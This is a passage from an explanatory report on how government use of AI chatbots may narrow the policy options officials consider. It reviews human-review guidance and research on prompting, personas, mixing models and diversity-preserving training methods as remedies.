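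Some agencies also use AI to read comments on proposed rules. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report, says that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use generative AI to judge whether each comment supports, opposes or is neutral about a rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

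Sorting comments by stance could hide the ones that contain new options. In the earlier aviation example, a commenter opposed permanent airspace restrictions and suggested temporary ones. Officials who saw only the totals would count that person as another opponent and miss the suggestion. But AI could also help officials find alternatives in thousands of comments, if they used it to group them by the change requested and then read the originals themselves.

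Former federal officials warned in the Bloomberg report that courts may overturn decisions made with AI. The law requires agencies to use reasoned decision-making, and people generally can't trace how current AI systems reach their conclusions. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports similar concerns that AI will make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

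That danger is probably smaller when a model only drafts text, because courts examine the reasons an agency gives and officials can check those reasons before they sign. It is greater when a model selects which comments get attention. If it leaves out a significant objection, officials may not realise there is anything to answer.

Ascher suggests testing models on past rules by comparing their summaries of the comments with the agency's own analysis. An agency could use the same test to count the alternatives the model left out. Ascher also wants reviewers to see the prompts behind a draft, which would show whether a colleague had asked for several options or only for arguments in favour of one. And he wants agencies to generate no more text than their staff can properly evaluate.

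Another of Ascher's suggestions is less reliable for this purpose. He recommends asking a model the same question more than once and being more confident if the answers agree, but a model that tends to give the same few answers will repeat them anyway.

### Guidance on human review

Official guidance on AI generally tells people to review a model's output. AlgorithmWatch examined guidance from the United Kingdom, Germany, Switzerland and several European Union bodies. The British government's AI Playbook requires "meaningful human control at the right stages" and tells officials to "review and validate AI outputs". Germany's federal guidelines call for human oversight and traceable results, but let each authority decide which steps can involve AI without losing traceability. Switzerland's centre for AI competence says officials must always be able to justify decisions based on a generative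 tool's results.

These rules are often called "human in the loop" requirements. AlgorithmWatch objects that they rarely specify what the human should do, so an official who skims a brief and approves it has technically complied. It also argues that checking for accuracy isn't enough, because a text can be accurate but skewed. A brief's claims about rent subsidies may all be true even if it omits landlord regulation.

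The Swiss rule, which AlgorithmWatch considers promising but not concrete enough, requires more than accuracy. It still wouldn't necessarily restore a missing option, because an official could give excellent reasons for choosing rent subsidies without comparing them with any alternative.

American cities have adopted similar rules. LexingtonKY.news' *Lexington council reviews AI policy amid privacy concerns* describes a policy in Lexington, Kentucky, that requires employees to review AI output for accuracy, bias and compliance with the law. A careful employee might consider a list biased if it leaves out every option that tenants favour. But in the guidance that AlgorithmWatch reviewed, "bias" generally meant discrimination against particular groups or views, and some documents didn't define it.

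Even a very good reviewer can't tell from a single brief whether offices are converging on the same options, so AlgorithmWatch argues that safeguards must compare how different people use AI. A central team could collect the options from many departments' briefs and look for ones that none of them included, but it would need another source of ideas to find them.

Senior politicians may face even less review than their officials. Friedrich Merz, Germany's chancellor, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a planned pension law and was astonished by what it offered, "even down to specific wording". He gave no details about the tool, and it's unclear whether any of its suggestions reached the bill. But an official who receives a proposal from the chancellor is more likely to ask how to carry it out than which options the tool had left out.

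AlgorithmWatch calls its findings preliminary, and its review of the guidance wasn't systematic. Written rules also don't show what officials do, since a good manager may ask for more options even if the playbook doesn't require them. Some of the guidance goes beyond checking for errors. For example, the German guidelines support trying several prompts for the same task.

### Options from outside the draft

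Many options don't depend on an official's brief. A councillor who won an election by promising to regulate landlords will propose it whether or not a chatbot suggested it. Opposition parties benefit from pointing out what a government has ignored, and a tenants' association knows which problems a subsidy won't solve. Governments may consider only the options someone has written down, but that is much less worrying if these people keep writing down the missing ones.

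There is evidence that outsiders change decisions. Commenters have persuaded federal agencies to rewrite rules, insurers forced a regulator to reconsider airbags, and an environmental group alerted Kingsland's manager to a hearing that the city hadn't held. Democratic procedures long predate language models and exist partly because officials have always overlooked things. So the government may still consider options that a narrow first list leaves out.

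But outsiders often join the process after officials have chosen an approach. A federal agency invites comments on a rule it has already proposed, so a commenter can more easily change a detail than persuade the agency to start again. Outsiders' chance to comment also depends on officials following the procedure, which didn't happen in Kingsland.

Outsiders may also use the same models as officials. Politico found that both congressional offices and outside groups draft legislation with AI, and Charles reports that members of both parties do so. The mayors of Everett and Bellingham told Sanford that some residents now use AI to write to them, occasionally leaving the prompt in the email. Lawyers who review ordinances use models too. The Texas City Attorneys Association's *LLMs in Municipal Practice* (2026) says that preparing an ordinance can now take minutes instead of hours, with appropriate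 human review. None of this shows that these groups' ideas have converged, since a resident may use a chatbot only to polish a complaint about a particular landlord.

Elected members can at least ask what a model left out if they know somebody used one. In September 2026, two commissioners in Fulton County, Georgia, argued about AI before a meeting, after a commissioner said some agenda items were partly or wholly AI-drafted, according to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026). Kingsland's council had no such argument before its vote.

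Nobody measured idea diversity in any of these cases. A study could collect the first list of options that a model gave each of several cities and every later version of the brief, then record which options people added or removed at each stage. It would also need comparable cities that drafted without a model, because review might add just as few options to a list that an official wrote alone.

Researchers would need the early drafts to do this, and governments don't always keep or release them. Britain released seven questions that its technology secretary had asked ChatGPT, then rejected requests for wider sets of prompts as "vexatious", according to AlgorithmWatch. The Athens County Independent describes a proposed AI ordinance in Ohio under which city staff wouldn't have to keep chat sessions used only as a drafting aid. If a housing official deleted the chatbot's original list under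 such a rule, the finished brief wouldn't show whether the chatbot had suggested landlord regulation or a reviewer had added it.

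## Whether prompts, training or a mix of models can widen the range

If rewording a request gave officials a much wider list of options, the dispute about narrowing would mostly be about how people use models, and a department could respond by training staff and giving them a page of advice. Several research groups have reported such gains since 2025. Others have changed how the models themselves are trained, which an official using a finished chatbot can't do. Nearly all the tests used stories, jokes, product ideas or everyday chat, so any conclusion about how these remedies would affect a policy brief on homelessness is partly inference.

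### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who attributed part of the narrowing to raters' preference for familiar text, propose a remedy called verbalized sampling. The user asks the model for several answers with an estimated probability for each, for example "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities". The researchers argue that tuning pushes a model towards the most typical reply to any request. When the request is for one joke, that reply is a particular joke, but when it is for a range of jokes, the reply is a range that should resemble the variety in the model's original training text.

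They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, using models from several companies and collecting 30 answers to each request. The table shows the average distance between answers, as a percentage:

| | One answer at a time | Lists of five | Lists of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling, which asks the model to list several answers with a probability for each, made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, but a plain list achieved between 59% and 89% of that gain. In human ratings, the probabilities mattered more for some tasks. On a four-point scale, pairs of stories scored 2.74 for variety when the model wrote them separately, 2.76 when it wrote them as a list, and 3.06 when it added probabilities. For jokes, the list alone produced nearly all of the gain.

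A user can also ask only for answers to which the model assigns a probability below, say, 10%. Zhang and colleagues plot the results for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where lower limits produced more variety. The probability is the model's estimate of how typical an answer is, and does not measure whether a policy would work.

Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones and lost less quality. Later tests are less encouraging about quality. *Creative Priming* (November 2026), a comparison that told models to pick unlikely answers, reports that the quality score fell from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5 nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) reports that stories shrank to single sentences unless the request specified a length. A housing official could likewise get ten slogans and then have to ask for the detail.

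The probabilities may also be unnecessary when the user wants as many answers as possible. On a set of simple questions in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o's first 50 answers covered 84% of the possibilities when the prompt asked for probabilities and 90% when it simply asked for a list of everything. A small Llama model did about equally well either way. Asking for a list is therefore the well-supported part of the advice for officials, while adding probabilities takes little effort and sometimes helps.

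Prompting for lists doesn't restore all the variety that post-training removes. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories from base models with stories from tuned models that brainstormed first or wrote several versions at once. The tuned models' stories were much less varied under every method, and larger tuned models generally produced less variety than smaller ones. For a housing department, though, the comparison with human writers matters more.

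### Giving each session a different starting point

One study did use a human baseline, and the best prompts produced a wider range of ideas than people did. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) distinguish two causes of sameness. The first is that every new session with a model starts from the same pooled knowledge, whereas people start from different knowledge. The second is that early ideas within a session shape later ones, which psychologists call fixation.

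Deng and colleagues asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness products each. They sorted every idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. Of the 810 possible combinations, the people covered 208 and GPT-4o covered 89. The gap was already present in their first ideas, and fixation didn't explain it, since people and the model added new categories at almost the same rate as they went along.

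The researchers gave each session a persona to vary the starting points. Personas of ordinary people drawn at random from a public dataset, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised the total to 208. Personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs raised it only to 164, perhaps because texts about them overlap so much. But the ordinary personas also made each session more repetitive, because everything in it followed from the same character.

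For that problem Deng and colleagues used a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps. The model wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from each other, and only then described the products. They gave people similar instructions. The table compares 83 people or sessions in each group:

| Who produced the ideas | Combinations covered |
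|---|---|
| People | 196 |
| People, with revision | 184 |
| GPT-4o | 85 |
| GPT-4o, with revision | 152 |
| GPT-4o, with ordinary personas and revision | 240 |

This is good evidence that a finished, preference-tuned model can supply a wider range of ideas than a group of people. The study measured only variety, so it doesn't show whether the extra ideas were good. The model also produced the revised lists all at once, but the unrevised ideas one at a time. When the researchers had it produce revised ideas one at a time too, the combined method still gave the most variety, but its lead over personas alone was smaller.

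The result conflicts with Dong and Yakura's, in which personas left every model less varied than people. This may be partly because Dong and Yakura used embeddings. Deng and colleagues found that the gap between people and an unprompted model looked two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as it did when measured with categories. For example, two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of 0.37, while a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope from the model scored 0.71. The tasks and personas also differed, so the conflict isn't settled.

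Newer models may need these methods more. In groups of ten, people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 4.2 for the more recent GPT-5.6-sol. The ranking of the methods stayed the same.

It matters a great deal to governments whether a prompt makes each list longer or makes the lists differ from one another. In the earlier ten-city example, halving a shared list's chance of omitting landlord regulation only halved the risk that every city missed it, while independent lists cut that risk about a hundredfold. Using different personas could move one model's lists partway towards independence. A central office that sent every city the same prompt with the same persona would lose most of that benefit.

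In the DOCKET tests, giving a model the role of a union representative hardly brought its claims closer to what unions had said. Counting categories can't reveal this limit of personas.

### Novel ideas in a shared space

Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAFix*, are more pessimistic about prompting. They wrote 81 short briefs, some fairly close to government work, such as a procedure for promoting diversity in a university. They combined these with 25 prompts and gave them to five models. Many of the prompts adapted methods designers use to escape familiar solutions, such as TRIZ, a system for solving engineering problems.

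Every method made ideas more novel, meaning further from what the same model produced with a plain request. Short instructions to go beyond the obvious generally worked better than elaborate methods. One of the best was to include "wild, futuristic, or playful directions". But the ideas from all five models remained similar, and their most frequent keywords leaned heavily towards digital technology. An official asking for ideas on homelessness might get several unusual apps for matching tenants with flats, but nothing about landlords' legal duties.

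The shared keywords are more convincing than the distances, which partly reflect the shared question. The study had no human answers for comparison. It also didn't give each session its own persona, so it doesn't really contradict Deng and colleagues. It shows that telling a model to be creative is different from giving it a different starting point.

Carichon and colleagues also found that adding a surprising adjective to a brief made the ideas more novel but more similar to one another, since they could all become unusual in the same way. The study didn't measure usefulness, so it can't show how many of the novel ideas a mayor could adopt.

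### A request an official could use

The parts of these methods with the best support fit into one request:

> List 12 policy options for reducing homelessness in a city of 300,000 people, by short title only. The options should differ in what the city does, who pays and who has a legal duty to act, not just in wording. Estimate the probability, beside each title, that you would have named that option if I had asked for only one. Sort the titles into types, replace any near-duplicates, and add five options from types the list has missed. Then describe each option in three sentences, covering how it works, its main cost and who would object. Do not recommend one.

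The short titles and the revision come from Deng and colleagues' method, the probabilities from verbalized sampling, and the search for missing types from a prompt in *IDEAFix*. This combination is untested on policy. An official could send the combined prompt in several new sessions, each with a different persona at the top, such as a night-shift nurse who rents or a retired bailiff. Three sessions would take a few minutes to run. Reading about 50 options and discarding the repeats would take much longer, and is probably the method's main drawback.

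### Changing what training rewards

Developers could instead make variety part of the training. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, point out that the penalty in ordinary preference tuning, β × KL(π, π_ref), does two jobs at once:

KL(π, π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly over answers. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is higher when the model gives answers that were improbable under the reference model. Since β multiplies both, a developer can't raise it to encourage variety without also tying the model more closely to the reference model's behaviour. In practice β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, if 80% of judges prefer one of two answers that were equally likely at first, the tuned model gives the preferred answer 99.9999%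 of the time.

Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, α. Training then maximises:

average of r(y) + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

The best possible result is:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

When α equals β, this is ordinary preference tuning. A larger α flattens the result. The table applies the formula to the earlier homelessness example, with β still at 0.25:

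| α | Subsidise rents | Build social housing | Regulate landlords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (ordinary tuning) | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Landlord regulation rises from about one answer in 150 to one in six, and the judges' favourite is still the most common answer. Because β/α is now below 1, the method also evens out the reference model's probabilities, which could in principle undo some narrowing from earlier stages of training.

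Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on a Mistral model with seven billion parameters. They compared it with the usual way to get more variety from a finished model, which is to raise its temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each word more random. High temperatures soon produced nonsense. Soft Preference Learning gave a better combination of variety and quality on all nine pairs of measures, though its quality also fell as α grew.

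In the maths tests, ordinary tuning did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school-level problems, with 128 attempts allowed, the more varied model beat it by 10%, since a method that fails once will usually fail again. An official who asks one question and uses the first answer may therefore be better off with the ordinary model, while one who wants to search for options would prefer the more varied one. Copying the judges' split exactly may also copy their errors. In the preference data used for the chat tests, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and much of that was probably error.

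*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for direct preference optimisation but changes which answers the model learns from. The method normally contrasts the best-scoring answer with the worst. In this version, the model writes a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. The developers then pick the rarest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred one and the most common of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one. If landlord regulation appeared once in a hundred answers and scored well, training would make the model more likely to suggest it.

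On a small Llama model, this method made invented characters' names, birthplaces and jobs up to 46% more diverse than ordinary tuning did, and made keywords for stories 75% more diverse, with similar quality. The quality test for the character task was unusually easy, since any correctly formatted answer passed. Policy options would need a reward model to set the quality threshold, and that model might score unfamiliar plans lower.

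*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, suggests that training methods designed to preserve diversity may preserve it only in the features they measure. Even after such training, the emotional arcs and openings of stories became more uniform. The paper's preliminary explanation is that raters have unstated preferences, which training amplifies. A model drafting policy options might similarly learn to offer twelve differently named measures that all involve paying someone, and none that imposes a duty.

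Officials can't apply these methods to ChatGPT or Copilot. A government that runs its own tool on an open model could, as Switzerland might with GovGPT, but it would need examples and judges suited to policy. ClimateGPT's wider range suggests that further training on a specialist subject may also help.

### Showing the judges more to choose from

Better preference data would help only if the judges saw real alternatives. If four answers about homelessness all recommend rent subsidies, no judge can express a preference for regulating landlords. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how often this lack of alternatives occurs with personal values.

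Researchers asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to pick their favourite replies to everyday requests from options that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. People's choices varied widely within every country. The English replies of 21 leading models were almost all secular and focused on self-expression, which matched 41% of the preferences people showed. Only 15% of the sets of four replies drawn from a single model included one with traditional values.

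The remedy was again to ask for several answers together, with the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, although the prompt didn't mention tradition, and the share with a reply that stressed economic and physical security rose from 30% to 53%. Standard training methods then became much better at learning any of these values. The researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries.

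A developer could use the dataset to train one model that serves religious users better and another that serves secular users better, but each might still give a narrow list of housing options. The dataset's everyday requests covered topics such as travel and writing help, so it offers little direct guidance on policy. However, a government could use the same approach to collect its own preference data and make sure that officials and tenants compared different policies instead of four drafts of the same policy.

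### Using several suppliers

The survey suggests that departments may gain little variety by buying several chatbots. For learning people's different preferences, four replies that one model wrote together worked much better than separate replies from 21 models. The models already gave similar replies by default, so adding more of them added little variety. *IDEAFix* also supports this, since its five models came from five companies.

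Other evidence is more favourable to mixing models. In the essay experiment described earlier, people who used two models had ideas about as varied as those of people who used none, and commercial models differed noticeably when they scored AI policies in detail. A second supplier therefore probably helps somewhat, but changing the prompt looks like the better first step and is far cheaper than another contract and security review. Officials can do both, provided they don't treat agreement between two chatbots as independent confirmation.

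None of these tests involved departments that had bought several tools. In practice, people may settle on whichever one is built into their email.

### Writing a list before asking

Helming and Marsh's June 2026 guidelines for AlgorithmWatch, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, focus on how people work. They apply whenever a chatbot might affect the options, trade-offs or reasoning in a decision, so copying figures into a table wouldn't count. Under the guidelines, one named person is responsible for how a team uses the chatbot, and someone else checks. The responsible person varies the prompts, consults experts and other sources, and keeps a short record of what came from the chatbot and what they accepted or rejected.

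In a fictional example, an official called Alex has to write a brief on traffic congestion. Before opening a chatbot, Alex uses the department's files to list the people affected, their interests and the likely trade-offs, and sends the list to a manager called Morgan. Alex labels anything added after using the chatbot, so Morgan can see where each idea came from. Later, Morgan asks a panel of experts for their own proposals before showing them the shortlist, because experts who see a list first tend to discuss what is on it.

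A housing official might spend ten minutes listing options before using the chatbot. If landlord regulation is on the list, it stays there even if the chatbot never mentions it. The evidence for this habit is indirect but fairly good. Dong and Yakura found that metaphors stayed varied when people had the idea first, and *Reactive Writers* found that early suggestions steered what people discussed. Neither study tested a written list of policy options.

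In the guidelines, Helming and Marsh also advise that when several colleagues have used chatbots, teams should treat similar answers as "shared influence" rather than consensus, and compare the prompts behind them. They recommend periodically checking a sample of briefs and records for framings that recur and groups that are repeatedly left out. In the fictional department, most chatbot answers began with congestion pricing, and the chatbots mentioned disabled people only when someone asked about them.

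Changing the temperature setting is a weaker remedy for convergence than the other suggestions. Helming and Marsh recommend trying different settings, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that a higher temperature didn't reliably bring in more values, and Deng and colleagues found that it didn't close the gap with people. Most office chatbots also don't offer the setting.

Helming and Marsh base their steps on research into how chatbots influence decisions, but they report no trial of the steps. For now the steps are sensible advice, whereas researchers have tested verbalized sampling, personas and the training methods, though on other tasks. The steps also take time, so under the guidelines managers should plan for the checks. An official with one afternoon may skip them unless somebody asks for the record. Incentives might help, since Jo and Raghavan's camera pitches became more varied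 when the writers earned a bonus for originality.

### Where variety does harm

An official who tells a chatbot to be diverse in everything will get some variety that isn't useful. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) divides requests into eight types according to which differences a user would care about. A question with one correct answer should get that answer every time. A maths problem also has one answer, but different ways of reaching it can be useful. Requests for advice call for different views.

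The researchers collected five replies to each request. When given general instructions to make their replies different or diverse, models gave about two different answers on average to factual questions with a single right answer, so at least one was wrong. The researchers then had the model identify the type of request first and vary only what suited that type. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet went back to giving one answer to the factual questions. All five models in the study gave more varied replies to open-ended requests than with the general instructions.

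Quality hardly fell when the researchers scored it with a checklist written for each task. It fell considerably when they used a general reward model and counted varied vocabulary as diversity. Some of the apparent loss of quality from greater variety may therefore come from measuring the wrong things. But language models did the checklist scoring, so an expert might still see a loss.

One brief on homelessness contains several of these types:

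| Part of the brief | What should vary | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| How many people slept rough last winter | Nothing | The figure and its source |
| What a subsidy would cost | Methods of estimating it | The prices and population data |
| What past trials found | Which outcomes the summary considers | The results |
| What the city could do | The policy options | The city's legal powers and budget |
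| How the ordinance defines "tenant" | Nothing, once the city has chosen | The definition |

The model also has to classify the type of request correctly. Commercial models did so for about 85% of requests, but open models for only about half. An official can avoid relying on this classification by asking for the facts and the options separately, and by specifying what kind of difference matters. A prompt such as "Give me diverse answers" doesn't specify this, so the model may propose the same rent subsidy in a different tone.
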